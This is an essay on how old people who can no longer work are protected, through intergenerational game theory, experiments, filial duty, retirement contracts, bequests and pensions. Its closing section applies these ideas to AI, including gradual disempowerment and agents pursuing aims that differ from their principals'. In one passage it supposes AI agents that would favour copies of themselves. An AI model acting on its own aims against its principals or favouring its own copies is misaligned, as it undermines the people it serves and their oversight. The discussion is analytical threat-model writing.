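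Old age is harder to insure against because everyone who lives long enough becomes old. Two partners of the same age are likely to become frail at about the same time, when neither has much to give. Need-based giving can protect them only if younger people also give. By the time those younger people grow old, the old people they fed will no longer be alive to help them.

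## What makes each generation support the one before it?

A woman who feeds an old neighbour today might be fed in her own old age by someone younger. Economists study this with an overlapping-generations game, a model in which each person is young, then old, and each young generation decides whether to support the old one. The old cannot repay or punish the young, but the young may still support them if a generation that refuses will get no support when it is old.

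### Eating less now to eat later

Paul Samuelson published the first model of this kind in 1958, and economists called it the consumption-loan model. The economist Karl Shell writes in *Overlapping Generations* that he introduced the present name. In 1975 Peter Hammond used the idea in a game about pensions, in which each young person chooses once whether to support the previous generation.

Suppose everyone earns 10 units of food when young and nothing when old. Nobody can store food. Eating *x* units in either half of life is worth √*x*, so the tenth unit adds much less than the first. A young person can give 4 units to an old one or keep everything.

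| When young | When old | Value of both halves of life |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Receives 4 | √10 + √4 = 5.16 |
| Gives 4 | Receives 4 | √6 + √4 = 4.45 |
| Keeps everything | Receives nothing | √10 = 3.16 |
| Gives 4 | Receives nothing | √6 = 2.45 |

A young person is better off by 0.71 if she keeps her food, whatever the next generation does. She therefore has a reason to give only if giving makes her more likely to receive food from the next generation. If it had no such effect, everyone would keep their food and each would end up with 3.16.

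The exchange can still be worthwhile when births fall. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a person who gave 4 would receive only 2 in old age, but √6 + √2 is 3.86, still more than the 3.16 she would have without the exchange. The example makes support look unusually attractive, though, because it assumes that an old person who gets no help has nothing. Someone who could still gather half her own food would gain less from the arrangement.

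Later theorists applied the idea to groups whose members work together for many years. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argued that people with finite lives will cooperate more if they belong to an organisation that has no end, and that it can even be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved that such a group can approximately sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, if they live and overlap for long enough. Punishing an offender may also hurt the punishers, so in the proof they get their reward after the offender has died and can no longer share the reward.

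The model also has a stable outcome in which nobody supports the old, since a young person gains nothing by being the only one to give. It can therefore explain how the Ingalik rule against abandoning people on journeys might have lasted and how another people could have gone on without such a rule, but not why the two peoples differed.

### When refusing is justified

Suppose Anna refuses to support her mother. Under the obvious rule, which is to support only those who supported their own parents, Anna's daughter Beth should then refuse Anna. But Beth's daughter Clara will follow the same rule, so she will support Beth only if Beth supports Anna. Beth will end up with 4.45 if she supports Anna and 3.16 if she refuses, so she does better by forgiving her mother. Anna can foresee this, so the threat of punishment does not deter her.

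The solution is for Clara not to punish Beth for refusing Anna if Anna defaults. The rule therefore has to be "support an old person unless she refused someone who was entitled to support". Beth then gets 5.16 by refusing Anna, because she keeps all her food and Clara still supports her. She would get only 4.45 by forgiving Anna, so her threat to refuse is now believable. Anna will get 3.16 for refusing her mother and 4.45 for supporting her.

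*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) describes a "defector-detector" strategy, in which a person gives support unless an odd number of people in a row directly before her refused to. A single refusal counts as a default, so she punishes it by refusing too. If the two people before her both refused, the second was punishing the first's default and is still entitled to support.

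Under a harsher rule, called the grim trigger, people support the old only if nobody has ever refused to. This threat is also believable, because after the first refusal everyone expects to get nothing in old age and so loses nothing by refusing. But if Anna refused, all her descendants would lose support, however well they behaved.

The more forgiving rule has a different drawback, since it gives Beth a reason to accuse her mother, Anna, of defaulting. Beth gets 5.16 if others believe that Anna defaulted and only 4.45 if they do not. A daughter who doesn't want to feed her mother could claim that her mother neglected her grandmother, and somebody else would have to decide whether it was true.

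### Three ways for support to fail

If people know which generation will be the last, its members have no reason to support their parents, because nobody will come after them to support them in turn. The generation before then expects no support and has no reason to give any, and so on back to the first, as in a repeated game with a known last round. A last generation that gave 4 anyway would get 2.45, less than if it had kept everything. Everyone can gain only if there is always another generation.

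Support can also fail if young people do not expect to grow old. Someone who expects to receive support with probability *q* gains by giving 4 units if

√6 + 2*q* ≥ √10,

so *q* has to be at least about 0.36. This covers everything that could go wrong, from an early death to a next generation that refuses. Smaller gifts require less confidence. For a gift of 1 unit, the threshold is about 0.16.

In the foraging and farming societies that Davison and Gurven studied, a healthy young adult had a good chance of growing old. A long period of helplessness is less likely. Suppose one person in four becomes helpless in old age and the rest feed themselves until they die. A woman whose mother is already helpless loses 0.71 by supporting her. In return, she has a one-in-four chance of needing support worth 2, an average gain of only 0.5, so she does better to refuse. If she had promised support before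 anyone knew whose mother would become helpless, her expected loss would have been only 0.18, and the promise would have been a good one. The young are therefore most tempted to break the promise when a parent needs support.

The last problem is that Clara must know both that Beth refused Anna and whether Anna deserved it. Bhaskar (1998) found in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* that support cannot last under even mild limits on what people know about the past if everyone follows a fixed rule without any randomness.

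To see why, suppose each woman knows only what her mother and grandmother did. Beth knows how Anna's mother behaved, but Clara does not, so Clara's treatment of Beth cannot depend on it. Beth then has no reason to consider it either. If everyone ignores what their grandmothers did, Clara will judge Beth only by whether Beth gave support, and Beth has no reason to consider whether Anna deserved it. In the end nobody's choice depends on the past, so nobody has a reason to give support. The argument works for any fixed number of remembered generations.

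People could get around this by choosing partly at random, but only if they are exactly indifferent between giving and refusing. Bhaskar found that if their preferences vary even slightly, these arrangements also fail and nobody gives anything. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, similarly found that cooperation fails in certain games when newcomers can see only recent history.

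Gossip might solve the problem in a small community by passing on what earlier generations knew. Clara does not need the whole family history if the neighbours agree that Beth is a decent woman who had good reason to turn her mother away. But this works only if the neighbours judged the case correctly at the time and still agree about it decades later.

### Students in a line

Offerman and colleagues tested Hammond's game with 77 students at Tilburg University. They lined the students up in random order, and each student saw all the earlier choices before choosing whether to help the person before them. A student earned 70 guilders for refusing and then receiving help, 50 for helping and then receiving help, 30 for refusing and receiving none, and 15 for helping and receiving none. After each choice, there was a 10 per cent chance that the line would end, so nobody knew who would be last.

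Students helped in only 5 of 31 choices, or 16 per cent. The researchers had also asked each student to write down a complete plan for the game, and these plans show why so few helped. Of 39 students, 28 planned to refuse whatever had happened before. Only two planned to reward earlier help or punish earlier refusals.

Another 38 students first read a recommendation to follow the grim trigger, with an explanation of why it would benefit everyone. They helped in 11 of 30 choices, or 37 per cent. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Eight students adopted the recommended plan and 12 wrote similar ones, most of them more forgiving, but 16 still planned to always refuse help. The published article, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), gives a more pessimistic account than the 1998 discussion paper. It reports that most students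 ignored the past even after reading the recommendation.

Students who read the recommendation helped 60 per cent of the time when the previous student had helped, and 29 per cent of the time when the previous student had refused. This difference was too small to make helping worthwhile, as helpers earned 36 guilders on average and refusers earned 42.50. With 29 per cent of refusers still receiving help, at least 76 per cent of helpers would have had to receive it for helping to pay as well as refusing.

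The researchers then simulated long lines of people following the students' written plans. Among those who had read the recommendation, the rate of helping began at 37 per cent and soon fell to 7 per cent, because a single refusal made everyone following the grim trigger refuse from then on. If these people had followed the defector-detector strategy instead, the rate would have averaged 23 per cent. Only two of the 77 students had thought of a version of that strategy, and in the simulation it still earned slightly less than always refusing. Some students also disliked punishing people, and five who had chosen the grim trigger on paper helped when it required them to refuse.

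People were more generous in an earlier experiment, although in theory they had less reason to be. *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1998) used a game with a fixed end, so support should have unravelled. Güth, Offerman and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study on the crowding-out effect of public transfers*, report that its players gave, on average, about halfway between the selfish amount and the amount that would have been best for everyone. Playing repeatedly may have encouraged them to give, but it is hard to attribute their generosity to the threat of being refused later.

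Having members of different generations in a group may not increase cooperation much by itself. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member paid attention to what had happened before, but the evidence that these groups cooperated more was weak at best.

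Support also depends on whether people have another way to provide for their old age. In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1997), players who could save for their own old age gradually stopped taking part in support between generations. Foragers who can't store much food have less opportunity to save.

All these players were strangers in a laboratory, and none had been raised by the person they were deciding whether to help. The experiments suggest that people seldom discover the necessary rule by themselves and that explaining it once is not enough, but real societies can teach it throughout childhood.

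### Filial piety

In the Confucian tradition of China and neighbouring countries, the duty to one's parents is called filial piety. It includes respecting and obeying them, supporting them in old age and honouring them after death. The duty falls on particular children, unlike in the game, so it is clear who has failed if an old man goes hungry. But it leaves people without children without this protection, which the Iglulik rule did not.

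Some countries enforce the duty by law. Singapore's Maintenance of Parents Act of 1995 allows people aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves to claim maintenance from their children. A tribunal, rather than the child, decides whether to reduce or dismiss the claim because the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child. This resembles the game's rule that someone who turns away a defaulter has done nothing wrong, except that the game's rule depends on how the parent treated the grandparents rather than the child.

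Law and gossip can also punish people before they reach old age. In the earlier example, a young person gains 0.71 by keeping the 4 units. If her neighbours can take away more than that by mocking her or refusing her favours, she is better off giving, even if she expects to die young. The Ingalik said they used ridicule in this way.

However, a strong sense of duty to one's parents can lead to very different treatment, because neighbours enforce whatever they believe the duty requires. Among the Caribou Inuit, the duty of pious children included helping a parent who wanted to die.

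### Teaching respect

Leo Simmons thought people do not naturally respect the old. "Respect for old age has resulted from social discipline," he wrote in his 1945 survey, quoted by Baker and Jacobsen. He later added that people can be indifferent to their elders' needs but can also learn to respect and look after them, and that each generation passes on what it has learned.

Baker and Jacobsen turned this into a model with three generations, in which middle-aged people make all the decisions. They put resources into teaching their children to value giving to the old, and when the children reach middle age, they give in proportion to what their parents invested. Parents have a reason to teach them because the parents benefit.

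If such teaching works, it avoids the problems that make the threat of later refusal fail. A woman who would feel ashamed to let her mother starve will feed her even if she has no children, expects to die young, and does not know how her mother treated her grandmother. Unlike repayment for past or future help, this motive does not depend on whether her mother can recover.

The evidence that teaching improves treatment is only suggestive. Baker and Jacobsen used Simmons's data to build an index of favourable beliefs about the old, such as stories that portray them as heroes, spirits or friends of children. The index has a correlation of 0.45 with good treatment. But old people's knowledge and advice correlate about as strongly with both good treatment and the favourable beliefs, so perhaps old people who knew a lot earned good treatment and also told the stories. Respect may also have produced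 the stories rather than resulted from them, and differences in how much ethnographers wrote could again have inflated the correlation.

Food taboos are a more specific form of teaching. The Chukchi believed that reindeer milk harmed the young. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari thought that ostrich eggs were too dangerous for younger people, but that elders had the power to eat them safely. Simmons found such taboos in many societies and thought that old people often manipulated them for their own benefit. A young man who believes the milk will harm him leaves it for others, so nobody has to watch or punish him. But the taboo only reserves food for the old, and somebody still has to bring it to those who can't walk.

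Baker and Jacobsen's model predicts that traditions of reverence will be strongest in societies whose economies are about midway between traditional and modern. Some earlier comparative research found that old people had high status in such societies. But Baker and Jacobsen point out that researchers have often failed to separate respect learned in childhood from respect for old people's wealth.

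### Teaching by example

In a story by the Brothers Grimm, a couple make the husband's old father eat in a corner from a wooden bowl because his hands shake and he spills his food. One day they find their small son putting pieces of wood together. He tells them he is making a trough for them to eat from when he is big. They burst into tears and bring the old man back to the table.

The economists Donald Cox and Oded Stark proposed that parents help grandparents partly so that their own children will see it and later do the same for them. They called this the demonstration effect. On this theory, parents who support a helpless grandmother improve their own chances of being supported in old age, even though she can give nothing back.

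The theory predicts that people will do more for their parents if they have children to watch them, but this is hard to test with surveys. People with children may see more of their parents because the grandparents want to see the grandchildren or help to look after them. If three generations of a family all support their parents, they may have learned by example, but they may also live in a village where everyone does this. Better evidence would come from care that involves no contact between grandparents and grandchildren, such as money sent to a grandmother far away. If parents sent more when their children knew about it, that would be hard to explain in another way.

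*Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995) compared games in which later players could see how earlier ones had behaved with games in which they could not. If people gave in order to set an example for the next generation, they should have given more when they were observed. They gave fairly generously in both cases, and being observed made little difference. Later players also showed only weak signs of rewarding generosity. The Tilburg students were more inclined to copy help after reading the recommendation, which gives the theory some support, but refusing still paid better. A child who watches its parents for fifteen years may learn much more from their example than a student does from seeing a stranger's choice on a screen.

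Even if the theory is right, the motive it describes protects some old people better than others. Grandchildren will see how their grandmother is treated if she becomes helpless while they are small, but they may not if she becomes helpless at 85, after they have left home. The motive also favours help that children can see, so parents might bring her to the table at meals and still neglect her at night.

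### Do pensions weaken the duty?

The economist Gary Becker argued that if the state pays pensions to the old, parents will make less effort to raise children who feel loyal to them or guilty about neglecting them. Children might then give their parents less, both because the parents need less and because the children were raised with a weaker sense of duty.

In *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, Güth, Offerman and colleagues tested part of this in a game with two families. Each player could give money to the parent before them and the child after them, and also paid a compulsory pension tax of either 5 or 25 per cent. A player's score was their consumption when young multiplied by their consumption when old, so an even split was best. With an income of 10 and no gifts to children, an even split required 4.5 units of voluntary support under the low tax but only 2.5 under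 the high one. The higher tax gave players good reason to cut their support for their parents, yet Güth and colleagues report that players reduced their gifts to children and not their support for the old.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on whether public support displaces help from family. Güth and colleagues cite one study in which social security displaced support within families and another that found no such effect. Baker and Jacobsen cite more recent work with similarly mixed results. Koda and Uruyos (2018) found that public support can displace private care, while Ko and Möring (2021) found that pensions in rural China increased both old people's well-being and the exchange of help between generations. An old woman with a pension can give her grandchildren small presents, so she may receive more help partly because she has something to offer again. The Chinese result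 is therefore weak evidence that a sense of duty would protect old people who have no pension.

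## Did property and contracts protect old people who had stopped working?

An old man who can no longer plough may still own the field. A son who wants the field has a reason to feed his father, even if he feels no love or gratitude and was never taught to respect the old. For centuries, many old people in Europe relied on this kind of bargain, and courts sometimes enforced it.

### Food, songs and cures

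Old people can control some valuable things even where nobody owns land. The taboos that kept reindeer milk from young Chukchi and ostrich eggs from young Ju/'hoansi gave old people something much like a property right in those foods. According to Baker and Jacobsen, elders on Pukapuka, in the Cook Islands, controlled how people shared food and kept nutritious parts such as belly fat and internal organs for themselves.

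Others sold what they knew. Old Navajo charged for their knowledge of magic songs and charms, and medicine men among the Pomo and the Lengua took fees for performing rites. Simmons had information on old men's fees for only 25 of his 71 societies, but he rated the fees at least somewhat important in all 25. Ethnographers may seldom have recorded the absence of fees, so the custom was probably less common than these figures suggest.

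An old man can sell his songs only if people accept that they belong to him. Otherwise, any young man could sing what he had overheard without paying. Under such a rule, a lame man can still earn a living from songs as long as he remembers them. People in several societies also believed that the old could cause or cure disease, which was a reason to treat them well, though a similar belief led to the killing of many old Sukuma women.

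### Trading a farm for care

Under a retirement contract, an ageing farmer handed over the farm in return for board, lodging and care for life. *Upland Families, Elites and Communities* describes an agreement from about 1784 between a widow and her son, Michael Peintner. She could live in separate rooms, which he had to renovate, and have the use of a garden and household goods, plus 120 gulden a year in interest. Or she could stay in his house after the first year and receive food, drink, clothing and only 50 gulden, which in effect valued her keep at 70 gulden a year. Either of them could end the shared household.

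Parents usually promised to keep working as far as they could, according to *Upland Families, Elites and Communities*. But some contracts clearly covered people who could not look after themselves. In the sixteenth-century Low Countries, a couple in Arnhem required their carers to help them on and off the toilet at any hour. Arnd, who lived in Leuven, was to receive hot pottage twice a day, fire and light, clean clothes and half the fruit from the garden. If he fell ill, he could spend up to a month in a hospital.

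Once a son had the farm, his father had nothing left to offer him, so the son might stop supporting him. Under medieval Swedish law, parents kept ownership until they died and could take the farm back if the child neglected them or mismanaged it. After a law of 1734, ownership passed to the child when the parents signed the contract, but the law treated the farm as a conditional gift, which the parents could revoke. Parents also registered their claim as a mortgage on the farm, so anyone who bought it had to go on supporting them.

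*The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century* (Lundh and Olsson, 2002) compares the pensions of freeholders, who owned their farms, with those of tenants on large estates in southern Sweden. The table shows how much grain each pensioner received a year in contracts where grain was the main or only support.

| Former position | Contracts | Barrels of grain |
|---|---|---|
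| Freeholding farmers | 54 | 5.6 |
| Smallholders and crofters in freehold parishes | 20 | 3.4 |
| Tenant farmers, Trolleholm estate | 73 | 3.1 |
| Crofters, Trolleholm estate | 21 | 1.8 |
| Tenant farmers, Karsholm estate | 24 | 1.9 |
| Crofters, Karsholm estate | 24 | 0.8 |

A barrel held about 165 litres. If the grain was rye, one barrel a year would provide very roughly 1,000 calories a day. A retired freeholder had plenty left to exchange for meat, clothes or help, while a crofter at Karsholm did not have enough to live on. Lundh and Olsson think that crofters with such small pensions had to keep working for a farmer or the estate. When one spouse in a tenant couple died, the survivor almost always lost half the grain, whereas a freeholder's widow lost much less.

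Old people could also contract for care with people outside their families. Gheert, an old man in Kampen, gave his house to an unrelated couple in return for food and lodging, although he had relatives who might have nursed him. A widow in Harderwijk made a similar agreement with a couple, which required the husband to remarry if his wife died so that the new wife could look after the widow. On the Duveke estate in Sweden, 69 per cent of contracts were with people who were not close relatives, compared with between 4 and 16 per cent among freeholders elsewhere in Sweden. The estate's tenants had no farm to pass on to their children, and the owner often had his own preference for who should take over.

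### When to hand over the farm

A farmer who retired early might live for decades without control of his farm, but if he waited too long, he would have to keep doing heavy work and his children might be unable to marry. In four Swedish parishes, farmers who gave up their land but stayed in the parish retired at an average age of 61 if they owned the land and 59 if they rented it. At Duveke, half of those who retired after losing a spouse did so within about three years of the death.

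Some people waited much longer to hand over their property. Lisbette van den Kerchove, in Ghent, had lived on the support of her daughter and son-in-law for 19 years before a contract gave them all her property, so she had time to see how they treated her. Reyner, in Kampen, handed over his property because he was old and could no longer make a living, so he may have had less choice about when to do it.

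Many families agreed in advance what would happen if they quarrelled. Mette, in Harderwijk, was to live with her daughter, but if they did not get along, the daughter would instead pay her 8 guilders a year, about 30 days' wages for a skilled worker. According to *Scope for Action in Peasant Retirement Provisions*, contracts from the Austrian lordship of Aspang between 1780 and 1829 usually included terms for living apart after a conflict. Some retired couples kept animals and the produce of certain fields, which made them less dependent on the farmer who took over from them.

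If these arrangements failed, an old person could go to court. Yde, a sick widow in Leuven, had given her property to a man called Arnt, who then left her in need. She had often begged her neighbours for help, and after they testified, the court cancelled the contract and Arnt lost the property. Jan, an old man in the same town, complained that his nephew, a butcher, had housed him in a slaughterhouse with an unbearable smell, but the nephew convinced the court that he was taking excellent care of Jan.

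These cases show that courts enforced contracts, but not how often carers broke them. There was no lawsuit when an agreement worked, or when the old person was too weak or frightened to complain. Yde might have lost if her neighbours had not known how she lived.

### When a landlord set the pension

A tenant did not own his farm, so he could not threaten to take it back. His pension depended on the estate owner, who wanted a successor able to pay the rent. The owner of Trolleholm cut some pensions that the parties had already agreed on from four barrels of grain to three. On another estate, in 1801, a new tenant paid his predecessor, Jöns Tufwasson, nothing because the inspector judged that Tufwasson had done the farm more harm than good in his eight years there.

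Estate owners nevertheless had reasons to maintain pensions. Parishes had to support their poor, and the estate owner, as the largest landowner, would have borne much of the expense if old tenants became destitute. Tenants who could expect a pension were also more likely to give up the farm to someone stronger. In German lands, tenants' contracts commonly set out what they owed to retired couples living on the holding, according to German History in Documents and Images' *A Tenant Receives a Lease Contract (1750)*. Supporting the old couple was then a condition of getting the farm.

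The estate owners usually left the new tenant to provide the pension. They reduced the tenant's labour duties in about a third of the contracts that included pensions at Duveke, and in only a tenth at Knutstorp. Karsholm had one retirement contract for every three farmers and crofters in 1855.

### The power to disinherit

Someone who leaves property in a will keeps control of it for life. Kathelijne, a widow in Mechelen, named her nephew as an heir on condition that he kept feeding and clothing her until she died. If he stopped, she could change the will.

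*The Strategic Bequest Motive* (Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers, 1985) models this kind of bargain. In the model, parents care about their children but also want their attention. Children enjoy some contact with their parents, but beyond a point they would rather do something else.

Suppose a mother in her last year has 60 units of wealth and two children. Each would happily visit her 10 times, but every further visit is as bad for the child as losing 1 unit. She promises each child 30 units for visiting 35 times, and says that a child who visits less will lose the money to the other. Both children make the 25 extra visits, because that is better for them than losing 30 units. If she had more to leave, she could demand more visits.

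The threat works only if the mother has a second possible heir. If she had only one child and would leave her money to nobody else, the child would know that the inheritance was safe. The children must also believe that she won't spend the money first. A house is therefore more useful to her than savings, because it is hard to sell without their noticing.

This power can protect a parent who can no longer work or walk. But it weakens if dementia leaves her unable to change her will, or if the child who neglects her also decides who may visit her. A retirement contract signed years earlier would still be valid, though someone else might have to enforce it for her.

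Bernheim and his co-authors tested the model by asking whether children were in contact more often with parents who had more to leave. Parents who get on well with their children may also save more for them, which could produce the same link, so the researchers used parents' lifetime earnings to predict their wealth. They concluded that bequests often serve as payment for services. Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, showed that children's own characteristics also have an important effect on contact. If a test leaves these out, an apparent effect of wealth could instead be due to the kinds of children wealthy parents have.

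Angelini (2007), in *The strategic bequest motive*, describes the results of earlier American and Japanese studies as mixed. Her study covered 14,690 adult children in ten European countries, all living apart from parents who were both alive and married. Children had more contact with parents who owned more housing and other real assets, but financial wealth made no clear difference. The strategic bequest model predicts this pattern if only visible, illiquid wealth makes the threat of disinheritance believable. Contact was also more frequent in countries where the law let parents choose who inherited a larger share of their estate.

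Angelini used parents' education and the number of rooms in their home to predict wealth. But children might visit more often simply because a large house has space for the grandchildren. Countries with different inheritance laws also have different family customs, which her broad regional controls may not fully capture. Her measure of contact also included telephone calls and letters, so it is weak evidence of who would nurse a helpless parent.

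How parents divide their estates is also hard to explain with the model. If they paid for attention, a daughter who nursed them should usually get more than a son who rarely called. Some parents did this. In 1545 a couple in Mechelen left their daughter an extra 100 guilders, nearly half a year's wages for a skilled worker, for her past and future care, and her three brothers agreed. But economists have generally found that parents divide their estates equally, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). This suggests that most parents do not pay each child according to how much they help, though it does not quite refute the model, because parents who threaten to leave a child less don't have to do so if the threat works.

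### Why reverence might peak in the middle

Baker and Jacobsen's model combines property with teaching children to respect the old. In the model, the right to keep what one produces can harm old people who do not work, while land ownership can support them.

Suppose a middle-aged person and an old person who can't work live off the same land. The younger person works the land and produces 10 units of food, half of it due to the land and half to the labour.

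| Property rules | Old person's income | Middle-aged person's income |
|---|---|---|
| They share all the food | 5 | 5 |
| They share half the food, and each owns half the land | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| They share nothing, and the old person owns all the land | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, the old person's land yields 2.5 units. Half of that, 1.25, goes into a common store, and the old person gets half of the 5 units in the store. The old do worst at this stage because people have begun to keep their own food, but land ownership is not yet secure enough to replace what the old lose.

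A middle-aged person who expects to be poor in old age has a reason to teach her children to give. In the model, teaching is worthwhile if

*yₑ*/*yₘ* ≤ (1 + *n*)*η*(1 − *δ*) / [(1 − *δ*)^(−1/*β*) − 1].

Here *yₑ* and *yₘ* are the incomes of the old and the middle-aged, and *n* is population growth. *δ* is the share of income that teaching takes, and *η* is the share of what remains that a child taught this way will later give to the old. *β* is how much people care about their own old age.

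Suppose the population is stable, *δ* and *η* are both 0.1, and *β* is 1. The threshold is then 0.81. When people share everything, or when the old own all the land, the two incomes are equal and nobody teaches. In the middle row the ratio is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so parents teach. The old person then receives a gift of about 0.56 and has 4.3 units to live on, while the middle-aged person has about 5.1.

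Old people therefore receive the most reverence where they would otherwise be poorest, though in this example it does not fully make up for their poverty. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Baker and Jacobsen likewise conclude that old people do relatively better at either extreme than in between. They also show that the same mathematics describes a society in which old people sell songs and rites to adults whose parents taught them to value them. A fee for a cure can therefore support an old person in the same way as a gift given out of respect.

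The prediction depends on land being important to production. If nearly all output comes from labour, old people who cannot work stay poor however secure their property is. Simmons's data do not really test the model, because a straight-line correlation between property and good treatment could be close to zero even if the true relationship were U-shaped.

### People with nothing to hand over

In the model, old people who own land have a secure income from it, but many old people had no land. In the towns of the Low Countries, roughly a fifth of people owned too little to arrange care through a will or a contract. In rural Sweden, children had a duty to support their parents if they could, and some employers kept faithful old servants. Lundh and Olsson suggest that many others worked as farmhands or maids for as long as they could, then begged or turned to poor relief.

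Some estate owners arranged a little support for the poor. At Karsholm in 1855, two crofters each gave half a barrel of grain a year to Ola Nilsson and his wife. By the earlier estimate, this gave the couple about 500 calories a day each, so they must have needed other food. In 1829 the Örtofta estate set up a shared granary, supplied by its farmers, which paid pensions from the age of 58. This spread the burden more widely than a contract with one family, but Lundh and Olsson know of no other estate with such a scheme.

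Property could also put its owner in danger. Once a farmer had handed over his land, his carers had to provide less food if he died sooner. An heir named in a will also gained when the owner died. The landowner in Tamil Nadu who overheard his family dividing up his land had something they wanted, but he had no contract that made them better off if he lived.

Supporting pensioners could ruin even families who kept their promises. On a farm in northeastern Scania, people remembered pensioners who lived so long that they impoverished several successive owners. The new farmer had to provide 12,000 litres of rye a year, as well as pork, malt, grazing for two cows and rides to church. The rye alone comes to about 73 barrels, far more than a couple could eat, so the story may be exaggerated. But the problem was real, because nobody knew when signing a contract how long the pensioners would live.

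### Pensions from the state

Sweden introduced a general old-age pension in 1913. It was low at first, but it covered old people whatever their previous work, so a labourer no longer needed a farm to exchange for support.

Gary Becker's argument that pensions weaken the sense of duty also holds in Baker and Jacobsen's model. If the middle-aged person in the middle row of the earlier table pays a tax of 1 unit to fund a pension, the old person's income rises to 4.75 and the middle-aged person's falls to 5.25, a ratio of 0.90. This is above the threshold of 0.81, so children are no longer taught to give, and the gifts stop once they grow up. The old person is better off with 4.75 units than with the 4.3 he would have had without the pension. But if a later government cut the pension, he would depend on children who had not been taught to give.

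Studies disagree on whether public support displaces help from family, but both findings could be right, because a daughter whose mother has a pension may send less money and visit more often. A pension can buy the grain and firewood that a retired farmer would once have demanded from his son, but a bedridden old woman also needs someone to come when she calls. To find out whether pensions reduce that kind of help, researchers would have to measure the hours relatives spend nursing separately from the money they give.

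## Would these mechanisms protect humans who deal with AI agents?

A retired farmer on a state pension depends on a government that still needs other people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people largely because they need them, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this need. If AI systems did most valuable work, nearly everyone would be in much the same position as a farmer who can no longer plough. No such economy has existed, so predictions about it rely on inference from other cases.

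### When institutions stop needing people

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Most people can buy food because somebody pays them to work, and firms produce what people want because people can pay for it. If AI replaced most workers, the money now spent on wages would by default go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to produce what people need.

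States depend on people in similar ways. They tax citizens' earnings and recruit citizens as soldiers, who can refuse orders. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil or other outside sources, known as rentier states, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that is funded by taxes on AI profits and uses machines to keep order.

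In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but gradually lose influence over what happens. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is growing.

A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People would be like a farmer who has handed over his farm. But just as Swedish parents could take a farm back from a child who neglected them, voters could remove a government that cut their income, as long as elections still decided who governed.

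The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a state that does not need its citizens will not serve them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still pays generous pensions. Institutions may therefore outlast some of the needs that produced them. But Norway still needs its workers, so it is only a partial test.

### Whose aims does the agent serve?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must be able to trace each agent's actions to its principal, the person it acts for. They also think the law must deal with agents directly, because agents make decisions that nobody reviews and pursue goals that can differ from those of their makers and users. This argument does not require agents to be conscious.

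When an AI agent faithfully serves a principal, the principal's motives still matter most. The agent acts on a daughter's affection for her mother when she uses it to arrange her mother's care, and on an insurer's interest in profit when the insurer uses it to decide which customers to keep.

Even faithful agents could change how people treat each other. An agent that can compare thousands of possible partners would often find one who offers more than an ageing friend can, which is bad for the friend. But agents could also make it easier to help. If someone can return only 1 unit of benefit, helping her is not worthwhile when it means giving up 2. If an agent reduces that to 0.5, helping her is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is at least one half.

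Agents that pursue their own aims are a harder case, because no human principal's affection or conscience guides what they do.

### Relatedness and shared goals

An AI agent shares no genes with people, so *r* in Hamilton's rule is zero and no benefit to a human, however large, could satisfy the rule. Language models learn from human writing and may resemble people in some ways, but helping a person does not make more copies of the model. If anything like kin selection operated among AI agents, it would probably favour those that helped copies of themselves.

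Developers might instead try to give agents the same goals as people, but shared goals may not protect those who can no longer contribute. The ants that left their worst-injured nestmates behind did so even though workers in a colony have almost the same evolutionary interests. An agent whose only goal was to increase a country's output would have no reason to keep a paralysed man alive, even if every citizen shared that goal. Valuing each person's welfare for its own sake would give an agent a reason to keep him alive, whether or not he could ever work again.

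Even agents with good goals may not be enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that each system could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole served people less and less. For example, a company's agent might treat every customer kindly, but that wouldn't help people with no income, because they wouldn't be customers.

### Could people remain irreplaceable?

Tooby and Cosmides thought that people could protect themselves by offering something nobody else could supply. AI could make this much harder. People using calculators still had to know which sums to do, but AI systems can increasingly work that out too. The owner of an AI system can also copy its skills, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people even as companions.

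Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can check 100 invoices or translate 20 letters, and a person can check one invoice or translate one letter. The system gives up five invoices for each letter it translates, while the person gives up one. Total output is therefore higher if the person translates letters and the system checks invoices, even though the system is better at both.

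This shows that the person could still have work, but not that she could live on it. If an hour of the system's time costs $1, it can translate a letter for five cents, so nobody would pay her more than that for the hour she takes to translate one. She could earn $10 an hour only if AI time were scarce enough to cost at least $200 an hour.

People often compare this danger with what happened to working horses after the tractor. Suppose a horse does work worth 10 a week and eats fodder worth 6. If a tractor can do the same work for 4, nobody will pay more than 4 for the horse's work. Its owner then loses 2 a week by keeping it, even if the horse is as strong and willing as before.

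Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and go to court, so the comparison fits best for people who have nothing to sell but their labour and no political power. Horses can still be valuable as companions or for sport, and some people might similarly earn a living because customers prefer a human nurse, musician or priest, though those customers would need an income themselves.

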